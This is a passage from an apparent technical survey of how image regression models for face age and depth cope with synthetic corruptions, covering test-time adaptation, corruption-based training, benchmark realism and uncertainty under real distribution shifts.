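Earlier methods compared all the raw features one by one, but in regression models many of those features never vary. In the house-number model, the last ReLU sets most features to 0 for every training image. The divergence divides by each feature's variance, which is zero for a feature that never varies. Aligning all the features diverged on that model, and SSA itself became unstable there when K was 400 or more.

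The face-age model is less affected because nearly all of its features vary. Aligning all of them gave a mean R² of 0.705 over the 13 corruptions, compared with 0.731 for SSA. Projecting the features onto main directions also makes the bell-curve assumption more accurate, because a single feature after a ReLU is often exactly 0, while a weighted sum of thousands of features is usually closer to a bell curve.

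The weights αₖ matter little, probably because the directions with the most variance are already the ones that affect the answer most. Without the weights, the mean R² was 0.728. The divergence matters more. When Adachi and colleagues replaced it with a distance that subtracts standard deviations instead of dividing variances, the mean R² fell to 0.628. Subtraction gives most of the influence to the few directions with large variances, while a ratio treats a halved variance the same in every direction.

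### What remains after each repair

The table gives the MAE in years for each corruption, sorted by the error of the labelled model. Adachi and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the corrupted test faces with their correct ages. The last two columns show how much of the gap between the source model and the labelled model each repair closed. For Gaussian noise, new statistics closed (32.00 − 10.37) / (32.00 − 8.44), or 92%.

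| Corruption | Source model | New statistics | SSA | Labelled model | Gap closed, new statistics | Gap closed, SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 15.52 | 11.51 | 10.60 | 10.03 | 73% | 90% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.00 | 10.37 | 9.05 | 8.44 | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 31.92 | 10.99 | 9.29 | 8.42 | 89% | 96% |
| Impulse noise | 32.02 | 10.32 | 8.95 | 8.28 | 91% | 97% |
| Snow | 19.76 | 10.55 | 9.50 | 8.07 | 79% | 88% |
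| Defocus blur | 10.12 | 7.23 | 6.05 | 5.21 | 59% | 83% |
| Contrast | 39.99 | 7.59 | 6.05 | 4.96 | 92% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 13.91 | 6.81 | 5.72 | 4.92 | 79% | 91% |
| Motion blur | 12.64 | 6.91 | 5.52 | 4.55 | 71% | 88% |
| Zoom blur | 7.68 | 6.69 | 5.09 | 4.53 | 31% | 82% |
| Brightness | 8.81 | 6.44 | 5.01 | 4.45 | 54% | 87% |
| Elastic transformation | 7.92 | 5.97 | 4.46 | 3.96 | 49% | 87% |
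| Pixelation | 9.65 | 5.40 | 3.27 | 2.64 | 61% | 91% |
| Mean | 18.61 | 8.21 | 6.81 | 6.03 | 83% | 94% |

New statistics account for most of the improvement on the most damaging corruptions. SSA then lowers the error by a further 0.9 to 2.1 years on every corruption. On zoom blur, where the source model was already fairly accurate, SSA reduces the error more than the new statistics do.

The ranking of the corruptions by error also changes. Contrast causes the largest error in the source model, but with labels its error falls to 4.96 years, while fog goes from sixth worst to worst, at 10.03 years. Fog leaves more of the original contrast than the contrast function does, so the amount of contrast left can't explain why fog ends up worse. A more likely reason is that the contrast function changes every photograph in nearly the same way, so a network can learn to reverse it. The fog function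 adds a different random cloud each time, so the network can't separate the cloud's pale patches from the face's.

The other results fit this explanation. Fog, snow and the three noise types all add random content to the picture, and the labelled model's error is above 8 years on each of them. Its error on the other eight corruptions is 5.21 years or less.

The labelled model's errors are only a rough measure of lost information. It was trained and tested on the same faces, so it could partly memorize their ages. Its error of 2.64 years on pixelated faces is well below the error that Paplhám and Franc measured on clean, unseen faces. Memorization could also explain the low error under defocus blur, which removes fine wrinkles but leaves a face recognizable. The errors under fog and noise may instead overstate the loss, because longer training might have reduced them further.

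The comparison uses MAE because the labelled model's published R² scores look unreliable. Six of the 13 are identical to the SSA scores, although the MAEs differ. The stated mean of 0.731 is also the same as SSA's, but the 13 listed values average 0.767. In a second test, where the model adapted and predicted batch by batch, the labelled model's R² was higher than in the first test for exactly those six corruptions and lower for the other seven. Someone probably copied the six scores from the SSA row.

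### Why methods for classifiers don't carry over

Many adaptation methods for classifiers minimize entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted class probabilities p are:

H = −Σ p log p

Lowering H makes the classifier more confident, which often helps because confident predictions tend to be correct. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested Tent, the standard method of this kind, on three classification datasets with the benchmark's corruptions. Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of each dataset, with average gains of 14% to 23%. The paper also found that, on every dataset, the change in the network that lowers entropy fastest pointed on average partly in the same direction as the change that lowers the true classification loss fastest.

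An ordinary regression model returns a single number, so it has no probabilities for adaptation to make more confident. One possible substitute is to reduce how much its predictions vary across altered copies of the same photograph. Adachi and colleagues tested this method, called variance minimization, with 32 altered copies of each face. The same method made their digit model predict the same number for every image.

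The face-age model also apparently came to predict nearly the same age for every image. Its mean MAE rose from 18.61 to 28.35 years, and its error was between 27 and 30 years for every corruption. Under zoom blur, the error rose from 7.68 to 28.42 years. The mean R² was −2.035, which is consistent with a nearly constant prediction about 28 years from the average age.

Another method, designed for classifiers, treats the last layer's weights for each class as a typical example of that class and updates them with the features of new images. A regression model has only one set of weights, w, which is a direction that separates young faces from old ones, not a typical face. When the method was adapted to regression, averaging the features of faces into w gave an error of 20.52 years, worse than no adaptation.

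SSA uses only features, so it also works on classifiers. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised a classifier's mean accuracy from 62.3% to 76.1%, while Tent raised it to 74.0%.

### Dependence on the batch

Means and variances are unreliable when they are estimated from only a few images. SSA's mean R² on corrupted faces was 0.668 with batches of 8, 0.690 with batches of 16 and 0.722 with batches of 64. Batches larger than 64 hardly helped. Batch size mattered especially for the contrast corruption, where R² was 0.651 with batches of 8 and 0.780 with batches of 128. SSA can't work with a single image, because the variance of one value is zero and the loss divides by it.

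SSA can make predictions without first adapting on the whole test set. In the batch-by-batch test, its mean R² was 0.721, only 0.010 lower than when it adapted on all the images first.

All these tests were run under favourable conditions, because every image in a run had the same corruption at the same level. The earlier results for classifiers on mixed corruptions suggest that a camera alternating between fog, glare and darkness would produce statistics that fit none of those conditions well.

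Adaptation can also add error when the people in the test pictures differ in age from those in the training set. The SSA loss is lowest when the average features of the test batch equal those of the training set, and the last layer's predictions then average the mean training age, about 33 in UTKFace. If a camera at a school sees only children with an average age of 10, perfect alignment would make the model overestimate their ages by about 23 years on average. The tests by Adachi and colleagues couldn't reveal this error, because the corrupted faces came from the same collection as the training faces.

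Classifiers have a similar weakness. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* reports that Tent stopped helping on all 15 corruptions when successive test images were strongly correlated, and accuracy fell by 12.65%. Video frames from a fixed camera are correlated in this way.

### Adding the directions outside the subspace

SSA does not account for changes in the features outside its K directions. On clean images, the features vary only slightly in the remaining directions, with an average variance of τ. Nguyen and colleagues extended SSA with Predictive Spectral Calibration, which adds a second loss term that is zero when the corrupted features have a mean of 0 and an average variance of τ in those directions. The method also compares variances along diagonal combinations of the main directions to detect changes in how the features vary together.

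On their own face-age model, the source model's mean R² over 13 corruptions was about −0.5. The mean rose to 0.563 with new statistics, 0.583 with SSA, 0.619 with the new method and 0.697 with labels. New statistics again closed most of the gap between the source model and the result with labels, here 89%, and SSA and the new method added a few points.

The new method scored 0.604 on corrupted faces without the term for the remaining directions. On the shift from house numbers to handwritten digits, it did better without the term (0.473) than with it (0.457). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that corruptions push features out of the usual subspace without changing what the image shows, while the features of a new kind of picture may need to vary outside it.

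### Adaptation of depth models

Adaptation removes less of the error in a modern depth model. In *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested SSA and other methods on Depth Anything V2 with six corruptions at level 5. They adapted the model on one set of images and tested it on others, so the gains can't come from memorizing the test images.

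The paper's own method, WeSTAR, combines two training signals. A slowly updated copy of the model provides target depths for heavily altered versions of each image, and weak labels indicate which of two points is farther away. The table gives the average relative error in percent.

| Dataset | Clean, no adaptation | Corrupted, no adaptation | Corrupted, SSA | Corrupted, WeSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
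| NYU (rooms) | 4.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| KITTI (streets) | 8.4 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| Sintel (animated film) | 20.3 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 24.1 |
| DIODE (indoor and outdoor) | 7.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

SSA removed 30% of the error that corruption had added on NYU but only about 10% on KITTI. WeSTAR removed more than half on both datasets. Part of WeSTAR's gain is unrelated to corruption, since adapting to clean KITTI images also lowered the error on them, from 8.4% to 7.2%.

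SSA probably has a smaller effect partly because Depth Anything V2 is based on a Vision Transformer, which has no outdated normalization statistics to correct. Depth Anything V2 also starts from a much lower error than the face-age model did under noise.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the damage lies in the features. Training only the decoder, which turns features into depths, left the error on corrupted Sintel images at 30.7%, while training only the encoder, which computes the features, lowered it to 24.7%.

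Adaptation can also make a depth model worse. TTT++, a method originally for classifiers, raised the error on corrupted KITTI images from 13.2% to 19.4%. *No Pose Estimation?* (2025) describes another failure, in methods that adapt a depth model to video by using its depths to reconstruct one frame from another. The reconstruction also requires an estimate of the camera's movement, which comes from a second network that can also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Adapting both networks in the obvious way can give worse results than no adaptation.

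### The cost in time

Using new statistics requires almost no extra computation, but SSA has to compute gradients, and some methods require far more computation. Upadhyay (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT³) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, considers depth models that train on each new image, by learning to fill in a hidden part of it, before predicting its depth. This training can take 30 steps per image. Upadhyay proposes to train only on video frames selected using the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and to keep the adjusted network until the next selected frame.

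*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured how much such delays matter for classifiers. It compared nine adaptation methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions under 16 kinds of time pressure, such as fixed deadlines. The method that ranked first most often without time limits was beaten in 211 of the 240 combinations of corruption and time pressure. If a method is so slow that it misses half the images, it must be twice as accurate as the unadapted model on the rest to match that model overall. An age or depth model on a live camera has the same problem, so SSA's improvement of one or two years in age estimates may not always justify the computation.

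### Training on noisy images

Developers can also prepare a model by training it on altered images. In 2019, Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise of varying strength to a classifier's training images. They compared this classifier with one trained normally and one trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image changes. They had removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for each corruption, averaged over its five severity levels.

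| Test images | Normal training | Trained with noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 42% | 68% | 58% |
| Frosted glass blur | 42% | 52% | 51% |
| Zoom blur | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 57% |
| Mean of 12 corruptions | 51% | 57% | 59% |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the contrast corruption fell from 82% to 57%. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine patterns (high spatial frequencies) and relies more on broad ones (low spatial frequencies), which fog and contrast changes mainly affect. Their measurements support this, since the noise-trained network was less sensitive than the normally trained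 one to fine stripes and more sensitive to the broadest stripes.

Training on broad random patterns made a network less accurate on fog when Yin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained the network with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to broad stripes, but its accuracy on the fog corruption itself fell from 96% to 91% at level 1 and from 74% to 46% at level 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns fairly easily but needs the broad ones, because these carry most of a photograph's content.

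More varied training images reduced the trade-off. AutoAugment improved performance on 11 of the 12 ImageNet corruptions, including fog and contrast. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, networks trained on every available corruption except the one they were tested on. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 73% to 94% on pixelation, but only from 90% to 91% on fog. The large gains are partly due to similar corruptions in the training set, such as the other noise types.

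### Training depth models on corruptions

Depth models can have the same trade-offs that Yin found in classifiers. In 2023, Kong and colleagues fine-tuned MonoDepth2 on one corruption at a time and tested it on the others. Training on a corruption generally helped with that corruption. But training on severe weather or movement corruptions often made the model worse on other types and could reduce its overall robustness.

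*Learning Depth from Past Selves* (2025) trains a depth model on images with simulated bad weather and tests whether adding blur and randomly erased patches helps further. With these additions, the relative error on unfamiliar datasets fell only from 0.143 to 0.142, and on the weather test it stayed at 0.104.

Zhang and colleagues train OpenDepth on a broader mixture of corruptions. Each training image has a 20% chance of reduced contrast, 20% of fog, and 10% each of motion blur and zoom blur, all at levels 1 to 3. The training fog comes from the same diamond-square algorithm as the benchmark's, so the model trains on the same kind of fog it is tested on.

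Training on altered images can even create a new weakness. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) tried to correct depth models that mistake digital zoom for moving closer. It trained a small version of Depth Anything V2 to give consistent depths for zoomed and unzoomed copies of an image. Digital zoom blurs the picture because it enlarges existing pixels, and the model learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom. Blurring a KITTI image without zooming changed the predicted depths by 1.1% before this training and by 29.6% afterwards.

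Adding a training term that penalizes any change under blur reduced this to 4.9%. But the corrected model's relative error on ordinary outdoor photographs from KITTI was 0.175, up from 0.138 before any extra training.

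## How well the synthetic corruptions stand for real ones

Software produced nearly all the corrupted images behind the scores so far. The scores matter most if they also show how a model will cope with real fog, a shaky hand or a cheap sensor, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. The standard corruptions don't account for the shape of the scene, and their five strengths are arbitrary. Developers can tune their models to a fixed list of corruptions, and the web pictures used to train some models may already contain similar damage. The benchmark applies one corruption at a time, while a real photograph can be dark, noisy and blurred at once.

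### Corruptions that follow the scene's geometry

The benchmark's defocus function blurs every part of a picture equally. A real lens focuses at one distance, so a sharp chair can stand in front of a blurred wall. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point or a full 3D model of the scene. They produce focus blur in four steps:

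1. Split the scene into layers by distance.
2. Choose a near or far region to keep in focus.
3. Compute the blur for each layer from its distance to that region.
4. Combine the blurred layers into one picture.

"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" simulates camera motion by turning the photograph into a 3D point cloud, moving a virtual camera along a path and combining the views. Nearby objects then smear more than distant ones. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels slides 2 centimetres sideways, an object 1 metre away smears over 10 pixels and an object 10 metres away over only 1. The benchmark's flat motion blur smears both equally, which is wrong for a sliding camera but about right for a turning one, because rotation shifts near and distant objects by similar amounts. The paper's fog follows the optical law, so it thickens with distance.

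Kar and colleagues applied 14 of these corruptions at five levels to 16,000 photographs from Taskonomy, a collection of scanned building interiors. If a corruption had a 2D counterpart, they set each level to give the same average SSIM (a measure of how similar two images look) as the counterpart at that level.

They then tested models that estimate depth or surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. Several existing methods for making models more robust, including training on the flat corruptions, lowered the error on the new ones, but it was still far above the baseline model's error on clean images.

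The table shows results for surface normals. UNet is a convolutional network and DPT is a transformer. Omnidata is a larger and more varied training set than Taskonomy. The first three columns give the average absolute error, multiplied by 100. The third column is for images with focus blur added in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects. The last column gives the angular error on OASIS, a collection of ordinary photographs without added corruption.

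| Model | Flat corruptions | Depth-aware corruptions | After Effects blur | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, Taskonomy | 8.15 | 7.08 | 12.86 | 30.49 |
| DPT, Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 | 12.39 | 32.13 |
| DPT, Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| DPT, Omnidata, plus flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| DPT, Omnidata, plus flat and depth-aware corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

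The flat and depth-aware corruptions rank these five models in the same order, and the order also matches for two more models that Kar and colleagues list. The flat benchmark would have been good enough here for choosing between models by average score.

Testing on flat corruptions was less reliable for judging an improvement. Training on flat corruptions cut error on flat corruptions by 10% but on depth-aware ones by only 3%. Adding depth-aware corruptions to the training cut both errors by a further 8% to 9%. *Omnidata* (2021), the paper that introduced the larger training collection, similarly reports that models trained with depth-aware refocusing handled both kinds of blur better than models trained with flat blur.

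Kar and colleagues also checked whether the images that cause large errors under one corruption cause large errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between two flat corruptions, 0.28 between two depth-aware ones and 0.30 between one of each. They conclude that the depth-aware set is more diverse than the flat set and overlaps little with it. But the differences are small, and the flat corruptions correlate almost as weakly with one another as with the depth-aware ones.

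To test realism, Kar and colleagues made 200 images with near or far focus, using both their own method and After Effects. The errors of a surface-normal model on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, much higher than when flat defocus blur was compared with After Effects. They used After Effects because labelled photographs with real corruption are expensive and scarce, but it is also software. The result therefore shows that their method can match a more laborious simulation, not that it matches real photographs.

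The method needs a depth value for every pixel, which most photo collections lack. Depth estimated by a model works nearly as well, since errors on images corrupted using estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on images corrupted using true depth.

### Spacing the levels by visible change

A fixed setting, such as the amount of brightening, doesn't do the same damage to every picture. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measure the damage in each image and not the setting that caused it. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visible information in the clean image x is still present in the corrupted image x′:

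Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′))

Δ measures visible damage to an image, from 0 when the image is unchanged to 1 when nothing visible remains. The method draws many random settings for each corruption, sorts the resulting images by Δ, and fits a smooth curve of accuracy against Δ. The score is the area under this curve, which gives every level of visible damage equal weight.

The benchmark's five levels leave large gaps in the range of Δ. Shen and colleagues divided that range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness, 54% for defocus blur, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur and frosted glass blur. Almost none of its images with Gaussian noise had a Δ below 0.5, so the benchmark barely tests faint noise.

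Such gaps can change a score considerably. Suppose an age model's error is 5 years up to a Δ of 0.5, then rises steadily to 25 years at a Δ of 1. The average error is 10 years over the whole range, but 15 years if the test images come only from the upper half. Gaps can also change rankings. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one classifier did better than a closely related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but worse over the full range.

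They also collected answers from 7,718 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people only when Δ was above 0.85.

People did about equally well under Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise of the same visible strength, but most networks handled heavy uniform noise better than heavy Gaussian noise. Corruptions that look alike to a person can therefore affect a network differently. VIF works only for corruptions that change pixel values, not for those that move the content, such as elastic transformation.

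### Whether visible quality predicts a model's errors

A scale based on what people see is useful for comparing models with people, but less clearly useful for predicting a model's errors. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) uses a causal diagram to examine the link between image quality scores and model errors. In the diagram, the image affects both its quality score and the model's prediction, but the score does not affect the prediction, so a low score does not guarantee a wrong answer. Low scores and wrong answers will reliably occur together only if the quality measure and the model respond to the same features of the image.

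The diagram alone doesn't show that image-quality measures fail to predict a classifier's accuracy, because two quantities with a common cause often correlate. Drenkow and Unberath therefore tested four quality measures that score an image without its clean original. For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity level in ImageNet-C, they compared the average quality score with the accuracy of three classifiers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was between 0.01 and 0.43. For single images, the scores were hardly better than chance at predicting whether the classifier would be right.

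Another model's confidence gave much better predictions. When the quality score was a second classifier's highest class probability, the rank correlations were between 0.73 and 0.98. They were about 0.94 to 0.96 with CLIP, which matches pictures to class names and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. But the best CLIP score predicted errors on single images only moderately well.

VIF compares an image with its clean original, so these measurements don't directly test the scale that Shen and colleagues used, but the causal argument still applies to that scale. Both studies tested only classifiers. A version for age or depth would need a signal other than class probabilities, such as the disagreement between several models. A tester with labels doesn't need a quality score and can plot the model's error against the corruption's setting, at more than five settings.

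### Training that resembles the test

The benchmark's rules discourage training on the test corruptions, but a developer can follow them and still train on something very similar. For example, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on images that overlay several shifted copies of a photograph. These images look much like motion blur, and the classifiers did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, although they had never trained on it.

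To measure such resemblance, they describe each image change t by its average effect on a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [ features of t(x) − features of x ]

The distance between a training method and a test corruption c is then the smallest gap between the average f(c) and any f(a), where a is a training change from a large random sample. The distance is based on the smallest gap because a few training examples similar to c can be enough to keep the error on c low. In one test, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training images had it.

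Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple image changes used in training. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training on changes closer to the test corruption usually gave lower error. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

They then built a second test, ImageNet-C̄. They wrote 30 new corruption functions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and selected ten that were as unlike the original corruptions as possible by a related measure. They matched the difficulty so that a normally trained network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 classifiers that differ in their training images. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints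 photographs in the style of artworks.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on the original benchmark. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian about 13%. Five other models, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from altered training images, did not perform consistently worse on the new corruptions, which suggests that the new set isn't simply harder.

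The remaining improvements also depend on which corruptions the new set contains. If it left out checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost no better than normal training. Mintun and colleagues recommend a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, because fifteen types are a very small sample of what can happen to a picture. The benchmark's four extra corruptions are too similar to the standard ones to serve as that set.

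Kar and colleagues' surface-normal results suggest the same pattern in regression, because training on flat corruptions helped about three times as much on flat corruptions as on depth-aware ones. The depth model OpenDepth trains on the benchmark's own type of fog, so measuring how much of its robustness carries over would require testing it on a different type.

In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) distinguish a requirement, such as robustness, from a measurable stand-in for it, such as the mean corruption error, which they call a specification. Specification overfitting occurs when a developer improves the specified score while performance on the main task or on another specification gets worse.

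Patch Gaussian doesn't quite fit this definition, since it did slightly better than normal training on the new corruptions. The noise training that Yin and colleagues tested is a clearer case because it improved classifiers on noisy images but made them worse on foggy ones. An average over a list with many kinds of noise would hide the worse results on fog.

Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that measure such additional properties. Of these, 62 also tried to improve the score, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. Only a few recommended how developers should use the scores. That use could become a legal matter in the European Union, where the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A system that meets the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law, so if a standard included a narrow robustness score, companies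 would have a strong reason to tune their systems to it.

### Models that have already seen the corruptions

ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so noise and heavy blur were new to the classifiers of 2019. Many recent models learn from billions of web pictures, in which grain, blur and compression are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images, and easily found pictures like those in all four corruption families. They also measured a Fréchet inception distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C; the distance is lower when two image collections have more similar features.

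The study introduced six new distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The distance from LAION to this new set was about 70. Many of the 58 classifiers tested had similar, high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differed widely on the new distortions. One large model recognised 99.8% of clean images, 45% of the mosaics and 25% of images covered with stickers. After training on the distortions, it recognised 81% of the mosaics and 67% of the stickered images, so the distorted images still held enough information for recognition.

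Li and colleagues argue that good scores on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity rather than an ability to handle new conditions. However, the best recent models equalled or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the new distortions, so they did not find recent models to be generally fragile.

Training on web pictures that include some corrupted ones doesn't make the old corruptions easy for every model. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, tested a CLIP model trained on LAION. It correctly classified 67% of clean ImageNet pictures but only 23% of those in ImageNet-C, and 6% to 8% of those with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. Naming the corruption in the text prompt didn't help. These results probably differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because they used 16 broad classes and many models with extra training on ImageNet, while this model had to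 choose among 1,000 classes with no further training. Web pictures with noise as strong as the benchmark's may also be rare.

Both studies concern classification, and neither shows that web-scale training has made the corruptions too familiar to test regression models. Noise still seems to be a useful test, since Gaussian noise nearly doubles the depth error of Depth Anything V2. The objection doesn't apply to the face-age model, which learned only from ImageNet and clean faces.

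Training a depth model on foggy pictures is fine if the test is meant to measure how it will perform in fog, but familiarity with the corruption is a problem if the score is meant to show how the model will handle a fault that nobody anticipated. Mosaics and stickers are better for testing unanticipated faults, but the results are little use for predicting performance in fog.

### Several faults at once

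Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their depth benchmark has no images with more than one corruption. Real conditions often combine corruptions, as when a camera at dusk records a dim scene with a noisy sensor and a long exposure. Kar and colleagues' low-light noise partly reproduces this combination by darkening the picture before adding noise.

Scoring each corruption separately can mislead, because two faults at level 1, the mildest, can together hide as much detail as one at level 3. The benchmark's level 1 contrast setting leaves 40% of the differences between pixels, and its level 1 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scene loses contrast first and the sensor then adds noise, the noise is as strong relative to the remaining detail as noise of 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20 would be at full contrast, which is slightly more than level 3.

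The order in which contrast loss and noise occur also matters. If software reduces the contrast of an image that already contains sensor noise, the signal and the noise shrink together and their ratio stays the same. Real fog lies in front of the camera, so it reduces the contrast before the sensor adds noise.

Fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, so testing every pair at all five levels of each corruption would raise the number of test conditions from 75 to 2,625, or to 5,250 if both orders are tested. A tester who knows the camera can instead test a few likely combinations, such as low contrast with noise for a road camera at night.

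### Checks against real driving data

RoboDepth offers the most direct defence of synthetic corruptions for depth estimation. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned MonoDepth2 on KITTI images with their synthetic corruptions, then tested it on other driving datasets. The model's depth estimates improved on nuScenes, including its night recordings, and most clearly on Foggy-Cityscapes. Kong and colleagues conclude that the simulations are realistic "to a certain extent".

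The largest improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fog in Foggy-Cityscapes is simulated too. But that fog follows the optical law, so the result suggests that training on the benchmark's flat fog helps with fog that thickens with distance. The nuScenes night images are real, so they give better evidence, but about darkness rather than fog.

The experiment shows that synthetic corruptions are useful for training, but it doesn't show that a model with a low error on synthetic fog will have a low error in real fog. To establish that, a tester would run many models on both synthetic and real corrupted images with known distances and check whether the two sets of errors agree.

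Two groups have compared synthetic and real corruptions for classifiers and reached conflicting conclusions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right. If the synthetic and real corruptions being compared affect a network's features similarly, scores on the synthetic ones should predict scores on the real ones, but otherwise they may not. Whether they do would then depend on the corruption.

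### Regression under other real shifts

Many real changes don't resemble blur or noise. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, collected eight image-regression datasets in which test conditions differ from training conditions. In one, a model estimates wealth from satellite images of African countries that were not in its training set. In another, a model trained on heart images from the end of a contraction, when the left ventricle's volume is small, must estimate the larger volume just before a contraction. Two of the datasets contain synthetic images, of cells and of chairs.

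They tested ten methods that return a range with each prediction, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. One of these, conformal prediction, measures the model's errors on a separate set of labelled images and finds the size q that 90% of them stay below. The range for a new image is then

from ŷ − q to ŷ + q

If q is 10 years for an age model on clean faces, the margin is 10 years for every face, including a very noisy one. The face-age model's average error under Gaussian noise was 32 years, so that margin would miss most of the true ages. The 90% guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

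All ten methods were well calibrated when training and test conditions matched. Under the shifts, each became highly overconfident on many of the datasets, with ranges that contained the true value much less than 90% of the time. The common corruptions would not have revealed some of these failures, because they leave the correct answers unchanged and so can't test a model on larger hearts or more numerous cells than those in the training set.

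The better methods in the study make no prediction when an image's features lie far from those of the training images. Gustafsson and colleagues found that even these methods were overconfident in many cases. Such a check could also miss a corrupted image if the corruption gives a face the features of an ordinary face of another age.
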